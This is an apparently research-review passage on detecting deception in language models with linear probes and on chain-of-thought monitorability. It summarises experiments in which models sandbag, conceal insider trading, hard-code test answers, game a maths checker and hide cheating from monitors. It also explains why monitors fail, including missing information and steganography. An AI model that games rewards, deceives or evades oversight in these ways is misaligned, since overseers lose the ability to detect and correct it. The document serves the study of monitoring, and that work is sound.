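Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for what a source-trained probe lacks. They used a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the roleplaying data as the source and three of the other datasets as targets:

- **Insider Trading Report:** the model acts as a trader and decides whether to report honestly that it used insider information.
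- **Insider Trading Confirm:** the model has already hidden its use of insider information, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none.
- **Sandbagging:** the model has instructions to underperform on some tasks and behave normally on others.

GPT-4o labelled each of 1,995 responses as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and Yoo and Skapars dropped the 766 (38%) labelled ambiguous. These included many of the cases where people might disagree about what counts as a lie. All the results below, including the ceilings, therefore cover only the clearer cases, although a deployed monitor would have to score the ambiguous ones too.

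For each remaining response, Yoo and Skapars averaged the layer 15 activations over all the tokens of the model's reply, which gives 4,096 numbers. They then trained a linear probe by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability. This baseline probe, trained on the source, scored 0.706 on Report, 0.874 on Confirm and 0.606 on Sandbagging.

The source dataset contains only 231 usable responses, 59 honest and 172 deceptive. With so few examples, many directions separate the honest responses from the deceptive ones perfectly, and the source labels don't show which of these directions would also work on insider trading.

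### Principal components

To narrow the choice, Yoo and Skapars described the activations with principal components. Suppose a model had only two activations, and they nearly always rose and fell together. The first principal component would follow this shared movement, because the examples vary most in that direction. The second, at right angles to the first, would measure the small difference between the two activations. A lie might change only that difference, and the first component would then be useless for detecting it despite accounting for nearly all the variation.

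The procedure is the same with 4,096 activations. It uses no labels and finds the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Yoo and Skapars computed the components from the source responses and kept the first 100, which they used to describe each response in every dataset with 100 numbers.

A linear probe on several components still has one direction, a weighted sum of the components. The ordinary linear probes that scored 0.998 on clean data in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* each used a single direction too, although the paper rejects the idea that deception lies along one. It found that probes limited to one dimension scored only 0.61 to 0.80, and that probes with five or more recovered the signal. The low scores show that one dimension chosen in advance is not enough, and the failures on other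 datasets show that the direction changes with the data.

The first oracle in Yoo and Skapars is a probe trained on target labels within the 100 components. It is trained on four-fifths of the target data and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating until every response has been tested. It scored 0.936 on Report, 0.950 on Confirm and 0.869 on Sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars infer an extraction failure, meaning that the relevant information was present but the source probe had learned a direction that does not generalise.

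However, this oracle takes its weights from the target. The second oracle tests whether roleplaying data could ever have produced suitable weights, or whether the only remedy is to label examples of every new kind of deception.

### The greedy oracle

The second oracle uses target labels only to choose which components the probe may use. The source data still sets the weights. The search works as follows:

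1. Set aside one-fifth of the labelled target responses.
2. Start with an empty set of components.
3. Add each unused component to the set in turn, train a probe on the source responses using only that set, and measure its AUROC on the other four-fifths of the target.
4. Keep the component that raises the AUROC most.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no component adds more than 0.001.
6. Score the final probe on the responses set aside in step 1, then repeat the whole search for each of the other fifths.

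The search selected an average of 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. The resulting probes scored 0.929 on Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging, each more than 0.22 above the baseline. Probes built from the same number of highest-variance components matched the oracle on Confirm but scored far lower on Report and Sandbagging, so using fewer components does not by itself explain the gains.

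So roleplaying data can supply workable weights for detecting insider trading and sandbagging, if the misleading components are removed first. The target-trained probe could not have shown this, because it can give a component any weight, while the greedy oracle can only switch it on or off. In Alzahrani's terms, the two oracles have the same target labels but different actions available.

A set of components that the greedy search misses might score higher, so the greedy score isn't a strict upper bound on transfer, although Yoo and Skapars call it an upper bound. The search trains about 1,400 probes to choose 14 components, which covers a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets. It also adds one component at a time, so it can overlook a pair that helps only in combination.

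### Why neither probe's weights reveal the useful components

Selecting the components that an existing probe weights most heavily would take less compute. Yoo and Skapars tried this with both the source-trained and target-trained probes. They ranked components by the size of their weights, adjusted for how much each component varies. They then kept as many components as the greedy oracle had chosen and trained a new probe on the source data.

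An invented example with three components shows how both rankings can fail. Each entry below is the average for deceptive responses minus the average for honest ones, in standard deviations.

| Component | Difference in the source | Difference in the target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Component A might reflect a phrase that liars use only in the roleplaying scenarios. Component B rises with deception in the source and falls with it in the target. If the components vary independently, the best probe for a dataset weights each component by the difference between its averages for deceptive and honest responses in that dataset. With the source weights 3, 1 and 1, the gap between the average scores of deceptive and honest responses in the target is 3 × 0 + 1 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −1, so the deceptive responses score lower on average.

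| Probe | Weights on A, B and C | AUROC on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Source-trained on all three | 3, 1, 1 | 0.42 |
| Source-trained on the component with the largest source weight | 3, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Source-trained on the component with the largest target weight | 0, 1, 0 | 0.08 |
| Greedy oracle | 0, 0, 1 | 0.76 |
| Target-trained | 0, −2, 1 | 0.94 |

*AUROCs assume that scores follow a bell curve.*

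Ranking by source weight selects A, which is irrelevant to the target. Ranking by target weight selects B, the most informative component for the target, but the source data then gives B the wrong sign. The greedy oracle selects C because it tests each component with the weight that the source data would assign. It still scores lower than the target-trained probe, which can reverse the sign of B.

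The real results resemble this. When components were ranked by source weight, the new probe transferred about as well as the baseline. When they were ranked by target weight, it did well on Report, worse than the greedy oracle on Confirm, and worse than guessing (below 0.5) on Sandbagging. A sign reversal would explain the Sandbagging score, but Yoo and Skapars did not trace the cause.

### Choosing components by their descriptions

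A team without target labels can't use either oracle. Yoo and Skapars therefore tested whether a language model could pick out the useful components from the source data alone. For each of the 100 components, they showed GPT-5-mini the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring source examples. The model described how the two groups differed and rated, from 1 to 10, how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low ratings to components that mainly tracked wording.

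No component received a rating above 6. Yoo and Skapars ran the ratings twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times. According to GPT-5-mini, one of these contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. Its explanation included the caveat that honest people also deny things and that liars sometimes invent elaborate detail.

| Probe | Help in choosing components | Weights from | Report | Sandbagging |
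|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None (uses all activations) | Source | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Selected by description | GPT-5-mini's ratings | Source | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Greedy oracle | Target labels | Source | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target-trained | None (uses the first 100) | Target | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On Report, the method recovers (0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) = 78% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. On Sandbagging, it recovers (0.662 − 0.606) / (0.832 − 0.606) = 25%. With the target-trained probe as the ceiling instead, the shares are 76% and 21%. Confirm is a weak test of the method because the baseline was already close to the ceiling.

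Two controls support the selection. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse on Report and Sandbagging, and the 81 components that GPT-5-mini did not select did worse on all three targets. The Sandbagging gain is still small. With 621 responses, sampling error alone is about ±0.045 on each score, although testing both probes on the same responses makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

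### Whether the recovered signal is deception

The target-trained probe may have learned a leaked cue instead of deception. The questions in the sandbagging data from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues come from different banks, including WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Most WMDP responses are labeled deceptive, and most MMLU responses are labeled honest. According to *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different*, predicting the label from the question bank alone gives an AUROC of 0.946.

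Nobody knows whether probes use this cue, and Yoo and Skapars's version has different label counts. But their target-trained probe scored 0.869 on Sandbagging, so recognising dangerous topics might explain its whole score. Testing on held-out responses would not reveal this, because they contain the same cue. A probe could also be detecting the prompt's instruction to underperform.

The greedy oracle is less exposed to this problem, because the roleplaying data that sets its weights does not include the question banks, but it is not immune. Suppose a component distinguishes dangerous topics from ordinary ones and has nothing to do with lying. The source data will still give it some weight, which will have the helpful sign about half the time. A search through 100 components can keep only those with the helpful sign. One way to check for this would be to shuffle the honest and deceptive labels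 in the source data and run the search again. If the score stayed high, the selection would be producing it. Yoo and Skapars do not report this check.

Their lists of chosen components give little support to the idea that one small group of components represents deception in general. When they ran the search on each full target dataset, five components appeared in the sets for two targets, and none appeared in all three. Random sets of the same sizes would share about four. Report and Confirm had no components in common, though both involve a trader hiding insider information. Different sets may work equally well, so the lack of overlap doesn't prove that each target needs its own. Choosing components on two targets and testing them on the third would be a more direct test.

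One of the five shared components, chosen for both Report and Sandbagging, was rated only 3. GPT-5-mini described it as separating talk of medical leave from talk of project status. Either the description missed what the component represents, or the oracle relied on a difference in vocabulary.

A causal test could help decide between these explanations, and Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that they did not run one. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) ran this kind of test on concepts such as sentiment and negation. Henry removed a concept's direction from the activations partway through a model and measured how well the final layer still separated sentences with and without the concept. Across 472 combinations of concept and model, separation fell by an average of 66.3%, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The test measures a change in activations, not behaviour, so for deception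 one would also want to know whether the model stopped lying.

The case also rests on one small model, one layer and one source dataset, and on averaging activations over the whole response. In the LessWrong experiments, a roleplaying probe for Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.221 on sandbagging when the author averaged over the whole response, and 0.577 when the author trained and tested a probe on only the last four tokens. A different choice of tokens might therefore also close some of the gap that Yoo and Skapars closed by choosing components.

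The evidence for an extraction failure is strongest on Report, where source-trained weights came within 0.007 of the target-trained score and a selection method without target labels recovered most of the gap. On Sandbagging, it is unclear how much of the ceiling, if any, reflects deception, because there is a known topic cue and descriptions produced only a small gain.

### Supervised ceilings that are too high or too low

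A probe trained on target labels can also be a poor benchmark because it scores almost perfectly. For example, the 0.998 that the Gemma 3 probes reached on clean data leaves almost no room to compare methods, and it did not indicate that the probes' performance would collapse when the style changed. Such a high score may mean only that the examples were easy to tell apart.

A high score also does not identify one best direction. In Gemma-2-2B, probes trained on half of Henry's sentence pairs classified the other half with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.999. But 250 pairs were too few to give a stable estimate of a concept's direction using a simpler method, which subtracts one class's average activations from the other's.

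A probe transferred from other data can score higher than the in-domain probe meant to serve as its upper bound. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect factual errors. One kind took as input the ten highest next-word probabilities read off at each layer. On biographies written by Gemma-3-12B, a probe of this kind trained on 256 labelled claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.638, while one trained on about 7,000 answers to standard benchmark questions scored 0.711. The transferred probe also scored higher for Llama-3.1-8B (0.711 against 0.645) and Qwen-3-8B (0.662 against 0.639).

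The larger training set probably helped. The result also depends on the input. When the probes used Gemma's final-layer activations instead, the biography probe scored 0.741 and the transferred one 0.558. Srey and colleagues also warn about inputs that consist of a single number, where a probe has little to learn beyond whether a high value means true or false. A probe trained on a small target dataset can get this backwards, while one trained on another dataset gets it right by chance.

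If a researcher used 0.638 as the oracle score and 0.711 as the baseline, the gap formula would give misleading results. A new method that scored 0.75 would recover (0.75 − 0.711) / (0.638 − 0.711), or −53% of the gap, despite beating both probes.

The target-trained probe for Insider Trading Confirm might have a milder form of this problem. After Yoo and Skapars removed the ambiguous responses, 122 remained, so each round of training used about 98 examples to set 100 weights. More labels might well have raised the probe's score, which would also have raised the ceiling.

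## Chain-of-thought monitors compared with an ideal reader

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor that reads it can sometimes catch a bad plan before the model carries it out. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* defines an ideal reader, who knows exactly how the model behaves, to separate two causes of monitoring failure. The chain of thought may lack the information the monitor needs, or the monitor may miss information that is there.

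Anwar, Bakker and three colleagues also ran training experiments with a different kind of oracle, which rewards a model for writing reasoning that a particular monitor judges correctly. The score from that training is not an upper bound on how well someone could read the original text, though it is easy to mistake for the ideal reader's score.

### The ideal monitor

The framework has four parts:

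- X, the prompt
- Z, the reasoning
- O, the output, such as a program
- Y, the property the monitor looks for, such as whether the program cheats on its tests

The model reads the prompt X and writes its reasoning Z, then reads both and writes the output O. The property being monitored, Y, depends only on X and O, so the reasoning matters to the monitor only as evidence of what the output will be. This assumption suits cheating on tests, because the output program either cheats or doesn't. It may not suit properties of the model itself, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested.

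The Bayes-optimal monitor knows the true output distribution, π(O | X, Z), which is the probability of every output the model could write after this prompt and this reasoning. It also knows the true labelling rule, g(Y | X, O). It combines them by averaging over the possible outputs o,

m*(Y | X, Z) = Σ π(o | X, Z) × g(Y | X, o),

and picks the likelier label.

Suppose that after the same reasoning, the model hard-codes the test answers 70% of the time and writes a general program 30% of the time. The ideal monitor puts the chance of cheating at 70%, flags the run and is wrong 30% of the time. These errors are due to signal absence, because the reasoning leaves the choice open and no monitor reading only the reasoning could do better. A monitor that read the program could be right every time.

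An ideal reader of the reasoning can never beat an ideal reader of the output. Real monitors sometimes do better with the reasoning, because a plan in plain words is easier to judge than code.

### How much the reasoning can add

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

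Even odds give 1 bit, odds of 90 to 10 give 0.47 bits, and certainty gives 0. Mutual information is the average drop in entropy about one thing after learning another. For a monitor that already has the prompt,

I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z).

Suppose half the programs a model writes for some prompt are cheats, so the entropy of whether a program is a cheat is 1 bit. If reading the reasoning always leaves the ideal monitor 90% sure one way or the other, 0.47 bits of entropy remain, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the model wrote the same reasoning whether or not it was about to cheat, the mutual information would be 0.

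A monitor that starts from even odds needs at least 0.119 bits of information from the reasoning to reach 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits to reach 90%, and 0.919 bits to reach 99%.

The researchers also prove a limit on the uplift δ, which is the ideal monitor's accuracy with the reasoning minus its accuracy with the prompt alone:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

Here the information is in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The uplift can't be negative because the ideal monitor can ignore the reasoning. The upper limit holds because the gain from any piece of reasoning is at most the distance between the label probabilities before and after reading it, and Pinsker's inequality limits that distance in terms of the information.

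In the example, 0.531 bits is 0.368 nats, so the limit allows an uplift of 86 percentage points. The actual uplift is 40 points, from 50% to 90%. The limit is loose mainly because the proof counts each shift in probability twice. When the chance of cheating rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of not cheating falls from 50% to 10%, and the proof adds the two changes. The total variation distance, which sets Xu's bound for single transcripts, counts the shift once, and using it in the same argument gives a limit of √(I/2), or 43 points.

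### Informative reasoning that reveals nothing relevant

Reasoning can reveal a lot about the output without helping the monitor. Suppose a model writes one of four programs equally often: hard-coded or general, each with English or French variable names. If its reasoning mentions only the language of the names, it doesn't help a monitor tell whether the program is hard-coded.

Picking one of four equally likely programs takes 2 bits, and the reasoning supplies 1 of them, so I(O; Z | X) = 1 bit. But half of the English programs and half of the French programs cheat, so I(Y; Z | X) = 0 and the ideal monitor is right 50% of the time, the same as with the prompt alone.

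In general,

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The last term is what the reasoning reveals about the output beyond the property of interest. In the example, the equation is 1 = 0 + 1. So reasoning has to be informative about the output to help a monitor, but that is not enough. Even if a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, that reasoning may not reveal the property the monitor is meant to detect.

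### Two errors of a real monitor

A real monitor has only an estimate q of the output distribution and an estimate v of the labelling rule. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an estimate is from the truth. It is the average, under the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the estimated one, and it is 0 when the estimate is exact.

Let ε be the average KL divergence of the real monitor's label probabilities from the ideal monitor's. The real monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε). To split ε into its sources, consider predicting the output and the label together. The true probability of a pair is π × g and the monitor's guess is q × v, so

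log (πg / qv) = log (π / q) + log (g / v).

The average of log (π / q) is the information gap, which measures how badly the monitor predicts what the model will do after writing this reasoning. The average of log (g / v) is the elicitation error, which measures how badly it would label the outputs even if it knew them. The monitor's verdict contains only the label, and dropping the output from the comparison can only reduce the divergence. Therefore

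ε ≤ information gap + elicitation error.

The information gap concerns evidence in the text that a reader who knew the model could find. Despite its name, it is different from signal absence, which appears in the ideal monitor's own errors.

For example, suppose a model hard-codes the answers 90% of the time after a certain piece of reasoning. One monitor treats the stated plan as accurate and puts the chance of hard-coding at only 20%. Another correctly puts it at 90% but gives only a 20% chance that hard-coding counts as cheating. Their estimates of the chance of cheating are 20% and 18%, so both clear the run and get the same score. The first monitor needs examples of how this model behaves, while the second needs clearer instructions or better judgement.

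Unlike the three parts of Xu's split, these two terms don't add up exactly to the shortfall, because errors can cancel. For example, a monitor that wrongly expected a general program and wrongly considered general programs to be cheating would still flag the run correctly.

One way to remove the information gap is to use the monitored model as its own monitor. The model receives the same prompt and reasoning again and produces several outputs, which a labelling step then judges. The predictions come from the true distribution, so q = π and only the elicitation error remains. The researchers use this to explain an earlier finding by Stickland and Korbak that a model trained to hide meaning in its reasoning was its own best monitor. The result applies to a model that continues from its own reasoning, and does not guarantee that a model will answer honestly when asked whether it is cheating.

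The researchers expect the elicitation error to be the larger of the two today, because current models are poor at steganography (hiding messages in innocent-looking text). Many known failures are errors of judgement, such as when a monitor is distracted by a misleading justification or follows planted instructions.

### Three levels of failure

In a follow-up, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list three levels at which monitoring can fail. They correspond roughly to the terms above:

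| Level | Closest term in the framework | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning omits the information | The ideal monitor's own errors | Signal absence |
| The information is there, but others can't easily understand it | Information gap | Extraction failure |
| The reasoning states it clearly, but the monitor gets it wrong | Elicitation error | Extraction failure |

The match in the middle row is only approximate. The trusting monitor in the example had a large information gap even though the text was perfectly legible, because it had no data showing that this model rarely follows its stated plan.

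Anwar and colleagues consider missing information the most pressing level, since no reader can recover what the text leaves out. Recent disclosures support this view. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised related concerns about their own models. According to OpenAI, as quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. The elicitation error may still exceed the information gap in such a model, but fixing both would not restore the missing evidence.

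### Training models that can cheat

For the experiments in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more frequent. They trained small Qwen models, with about 7 billion parameters, on three tasks with flawed rewards:

- **MBPP:** the model writes short Python programs. It sees two tests and earns the reward for passing them, while a third test stays hidden. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden one counts as a hack.
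- **BigMath:** the model solves hard maths problems, but the checker also accepts any negative number. The model's instructions hint at this.
- **Lean4:** the model translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It earns the reward if the translation compiles, even if it has replaced the theorem with the word "True".

The monitor, another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, received the problem and the reasoning but not the output. The researchers trained some models on the flawed task reward alone and others on the task reward plus a monitor reward, which is given when the monitor detects no cheating. They also trained models on these two rewards plus either a label-free reward or an oracle reward. As a reference, they trained models on the true reward, which is given only for doing the task properly.

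The label-free reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output. The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, each with reasoning zₖ. For an attempt with reasoning z and output o, the estimate is

log π(o | z, x) − log [average over the 16 attempts of π(o | zₖ, x)].

If an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across all 16 pieces of reasoning, the estimate is log 4, or about 1.4 nats. If every piece of reasoning makes the output equally likely, the estimate is 0. Computing it doesn't require labels for which outputs are hacks.

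The oracle reward does need labels. It pays +1 when the monitor's verdict matches the truth and −1 when it doesn't.

| Reward | MBPP | BigMath | Lean4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 92.5% (95.7%) | 31.9% (99.1%) | 16.0% (85.1%) |
| Task + monitor | 28.5% (72.0%) | 6.4% (96.9%) | 0.8% (98.4%) |
| Task + monitor + label-free | 88.9% (11.9%) | 94.3% (1.3%) | 51.2% (25.8%) |
| Task + monitor + oracle | 94.4% (5.5%) | 94.4% (0.7%) | 80.8% (6.3%) |
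| True reward | 92.1% (7.0%) | 90.2% (2.6%) | 78.7% (7.2%) |

*Monitor accuracy at the end of training, with the share of outputs that were hacks in brackets.*

Earlier work had linked misleading reasoning to training against a monitor. Here, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply on BigMath and Lean4 even though the model was trained only on the task reward and gained nothing by fooling anyone. Accuracy stayed high on MBPP, where in one example the model wrote openly that it would hard-code the results.

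Adding the monitor reward worsened results on all three tasks. In one BigMath run, the model reached the correct answer, 285714, in its reasoning but then submitted −285714. The monitor correctly judged the reasoning genuine. The monitor's instructions did not mention negative numbers.

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) found the same problem with larger models and a much stronger monitor, GPT-5.6-luna. They trained three models on flawed rewards in three tasks, with no reward for evading a monitor. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In one task, models learned to write up to three times the permitted length while mostly reasoning about staying within the limit.

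### Accuracy when nearly everything is a hack

On BigMath, 99.1% of outputs under the task reward were hacks, so an ideal monitor with information about the model's usual behavior could flag every output and be right at least 99.1% of the time. It could do this from the prompt alone, so the reasoning could add at most 0.9 points. By the framework's own measure, the real monitor's fall to 31.9% was therefore all monitor error. Much of that error arose because the monitor lacked the information that this model submits negative answers after honest-looking work.

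That conclusion is correct but not very useful, because a monitor that flags everything has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Yan and Hewitt's main measure multiplies the share of hacks the monitor catches by the share of honest outputs it clears, so flagging everything scores 0.

High accuracies can mislead in the same way. On MBPP with the oracle reward, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 94.5% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the real monitor. On BigMath it would be right 99.3% of the time, compared with the real monitor's 94.4%. These accuracies are therefore almost no guide to how many of the remaining hacks the monitor caught.

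### What the oracle reward pays for

The researchers describe the oracle as an optimistic upper bound on what training with a monitor in mind can achieve in practice. Starting from the models trained on task and monitor rewards, the label-free reward closes 92% of the gap to the oracle on MBPP, nearly 100% on BigMath and 63% on Lean4.

But models trained on the true reward recover 95% to 97% of the same gap on all three tasks, although nothing in their training encouraged clear reasoning. They learned to cheat less, which makes the monitor more accurate because it is usually right about honest work. Most of the oracle's gain in accuracy could therefore come from changing what the model does rather than how clearly it explains itself.

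Adding up the rewards shows why. On MBPP, the task reward is 1 or 0, and the monitor and oracle rewards are each +1 or −1:

| Behaviour | Task + monitor | Task + monitor + oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem honestly; monitor clears it | 2 | 3 |
| Tries honestly and fails; monitor clears it | 1 | 2 |
| Cheats openly; monitor flags it | 0 | 1 |
| Cheats and hides it; monitor clears it | 2 | 1 |

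Without the oracle, hidden cheating earns the same reward as an honest solution and is often easier. Adding the oracle makes even an honest failure earn more than any kind of cheating. The label-free bonus is at most 0.5 on MBPP, but it can still determine whether hidden cheating or an honest solution earns more, because both otherwise earn 2.

The oracle's score describes new transcripts from a model that behaves differently, so it can't be an upper bound for the transcripts that the original monitor failed to read. This oracle changes the monitored model's responses and keeps the monitor fixed, unlike the deception-probe oracles of Yoo and Skapars, which changed only the probe. The reward also depends on one monitor's verdicts, so a model could learn to suit that monitor's quirks without becoming clearer to other readers.

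It may not be a firm limit on training either. According to Anwar and colleagues, earlier attempts to reward monitor accuracy directly brought limited, inconsistent gains, perhaps because a right-or-wrong signal gives a model little guidance on how to change its reasoning.

Estimating a ceiling for the original text would require leaving that text unchanged. On MBPP, one could take each piece of reasoning from the cheating model, have the same model write 100 programs from it, and run the hidden test on all of them. If 70 of the programs were hacks, the ideal monitor would flag that reasoning and be right about 70% of the time. Averaging over many pieces of reasoning would approximate the Bayes-optimal monitor's accuracy. Comparing that accuracy with the share of hacks would show how much the reasoning added.

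### Revealing bad behaviour or replacing it

Training can make a model easier to monitor in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning exposes what it is doing. In replacement, both the reasoning and the behaviour change.

They tested this on an MBPP model that had learned to hide its cheating. They trained it further with a version of the label-free reward that concentrates on the least informative reasoning. A constraint discouraged the model from changing which programs it writes after a given piece of reasoning, and so from inventing a private code.

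| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that were hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Outputs that passed all tests | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Hacks that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False-positive rate | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Balanced accuracy rose from about 49% to 67%. This is better evidence of readable reasoning than the accuracies in the earlier experiments, because balanced accuracy doesn't rise merely when hacks become rarer. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain, since a model rewarded for length wrote about as much and the monitor caught only 3.9% of its hacks.

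To trace the change in behaviour, they had one version of the model write code from the other's reasoning. Most of the improvement in passing programs was replacement, because it came from the new reasoning, which the old model could already turn into correct code. The higher catch rate on the remaining hacks is consistent with revelation, but those hacks are also a different set of cases from the original ones.

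The label-free reward can also encourage the wrong kind of information. It measures how much information the model itself can get from the reasoning, so a private code would score well. A separate experiment in the earlier paper rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while convincing the monitor that it would fail. In one of the five runs that added the label-free reward, the model wrote stories in Korean about the cost of travelling between cities and then gave a numerical answer. This run had the highest information estimate of any, but the monitor rejected the reasoning and the model usually got the equations wrong. The reward had countered signal absence but widened the information gap.

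### Lean4 and the judge behind its labels

On Lean4, the label-free reward raised the information estimate to 0.059, compared with 0.018 under the oracle reward, but monitor accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 80.8% under the oracle reward. The reasoning trained with the label-free reward was therefore more informative about the output but less useful to the monitor. The example of the variable names shows that this can happen.

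A lack of signal can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning contained the complete Lean translation, word for word, in 53% of cases. Deleting the copied passages barely changed the monitor's accuracy, which went from 51.2% to 51.6%. So the monitor could often read the output in the reasoning but apparently made little use of it.

The labels may explain part of the disagreement. A hidden test determines whether an MBPP program is a hack, but there is no easy and reliable check for whether a Lean translation is faithful. The compiler checks only that the translation is valid Lean, and a language-model judge decides whether it means the same as the original statement. The judge's instructions were to reject any translation that omitted an important condition, whereas the monitor's were to look for an intention to distort the statement and to excuse honest mistakes.

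In one run, the model had to state in Lean that 1729 is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways. It described a sensible plan, but its translation did not properly express "smallest". The judge labelled the translation unfaithful, while the monitor found no bad intention. The experiment counts this as a monitor error, although the monitor may have followed its instructions correctly.

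In the framework, this mismatch is part of the elicitation error, because the monitor applies a different rule from the one that defines the labels. A more capable monitor with the same instructions would still disagree with the judge about honest mistakes. The oracle reward uses the judge's verdicts as ground truth, so it also trains the model to avoid cases where the monitor's instructions conflict with the judge's.

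## Influences that the chain of thought does not mention

The Lean4 monitor failed to use evidence that was in the text. A different problem arises when a detail in the prompt changes the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention its influence. To find such cases, researchers need to know what influenced the answer without relying on the model's account.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, get this knowledge by experiment. They ask a model to diagnose a patient, delete one detail from the prompt, such as the patient's sex, and measure how much less often the model reaches the same diagnosis. The drop gives a minimum for how often the detail affected the diagnosis, which they compare with how often the model's reasoning cites the detail as a factor. As with Xu's replays, a deployed monitor sees only one response,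 so it can't compare the model's diagnoses with and without the detail.

### From two answer rates to a score

Take an invented example in which a model diagnoses the same patient 1,000 times with the patient's sex in the prompt and 1,000 times without it. The target answer is the correct diagnosis. The model gives it 60% of the time with the detail (p₁) and 45% of the time without it (p₀). The total effect is the difference:

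total effect = p₁ − p₀ = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15

The excess fraction, a measure from epidemiology, is the total effect as a share of the target answers given with the detail present:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25

Without the patient's sex, the model is right 450 times, so other evidence and luck can account for at most 450 of the 600 correct answers. The patient's sex must have influenced at least the remaining 150, or 25%. The true share could be higher, because the model may have relied on the patient's sex in all 600 responses even if it could have reached 450 of those answers without it.

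A second language model, the judge, then reads the reasoning behind the 600 correct answers and finds that 30 of them (5%) use the patient's sex in an argument. The monitorability score is

M = min(1, share that state the influence / R) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2

A score below 1 means the influence appears in the reasoning less often than it must have occurred. OpenAI researchers introduced this score in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Their full metric multiplies it by the geometric mean of two true-negative rates to penalise false alarms.

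The score is unreliable when the total effect is close to zero, because chance alone makes about half of such estimates positive. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report being misled by this in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Late in a training run, a model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and noise in the score made its sandbagging seem harder to monitor. They now use one batch of responses to decide which cases to keep and another to compute the score. With a single batch, cases that passed the filter by luck would have an inflated R, which would make the score too low and produce false monitoring failures.

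Bürger and colleagues also split their samples into batches of 1,000 responses and keep only cases with a total effect above 8 percentage points. For one dataset, the full design would require about 23 million responses, but they avoid generating many of these by dropping unpromising cases early.

### Four levels of necessity

A model may leave an influence out of its chain of thought because it already had its answer and wrote the reasoning afterwards to justify it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues explained earlier monitoring failures this way in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They argued that reasoning becomes monitorable when the model needs it to do the task, and monitoring was perfect or nearly so in their experiments on such tasks.

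Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of "necessary", each of which also meets the conditions of the levels before it. A forward pass is one run through the network, which produces one token.

| Level | What needs the reasoning | Example with a patient's age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The diagnosis is easy, and the model could give it at once |
| 1 | The answer | The model must first convert the laboratory values, but can then take age into account in a single pass |
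| 2 | The influence itself | Age slightly biases many steps of the reasoning, and the model can't add its effect at the end |
| 3.m | At least m consecutive passes devoted mainly to the influence | The model has to work out at length what the patient's age implies |

To test for Level 1, they skip the model's reasoning by starting its response with "The final answer is:" and read off the probability of the target answer. If it is below 1%, they conclude that the model needed its reasoning to reach that answer. In the invented example, a probability of 0.4% would make the score of 0.2 a failure at Level 1. The test only works on hard questions with many possible answers, because a model guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

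Passing this test shows that the model had not reached its answer before it began reasoning. The model may still reach its answer halfway through and use the rest of the chain of thought to justify it.

The same distinctions apply to misbehaviour. Reasoning can be necessary for a task but not for cheating on it. For example, a model may need pages of reasoning to understand a programming task and realise that it can't solve it, but hardly any to decide to hard-code the test results.

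### The thyroid experiment

Bürger and colleagues used four datasets:

- **Hinted questions:** multiple-choice questions with a remark that favours one option, included as a check because models can follow the hint without reasoning.
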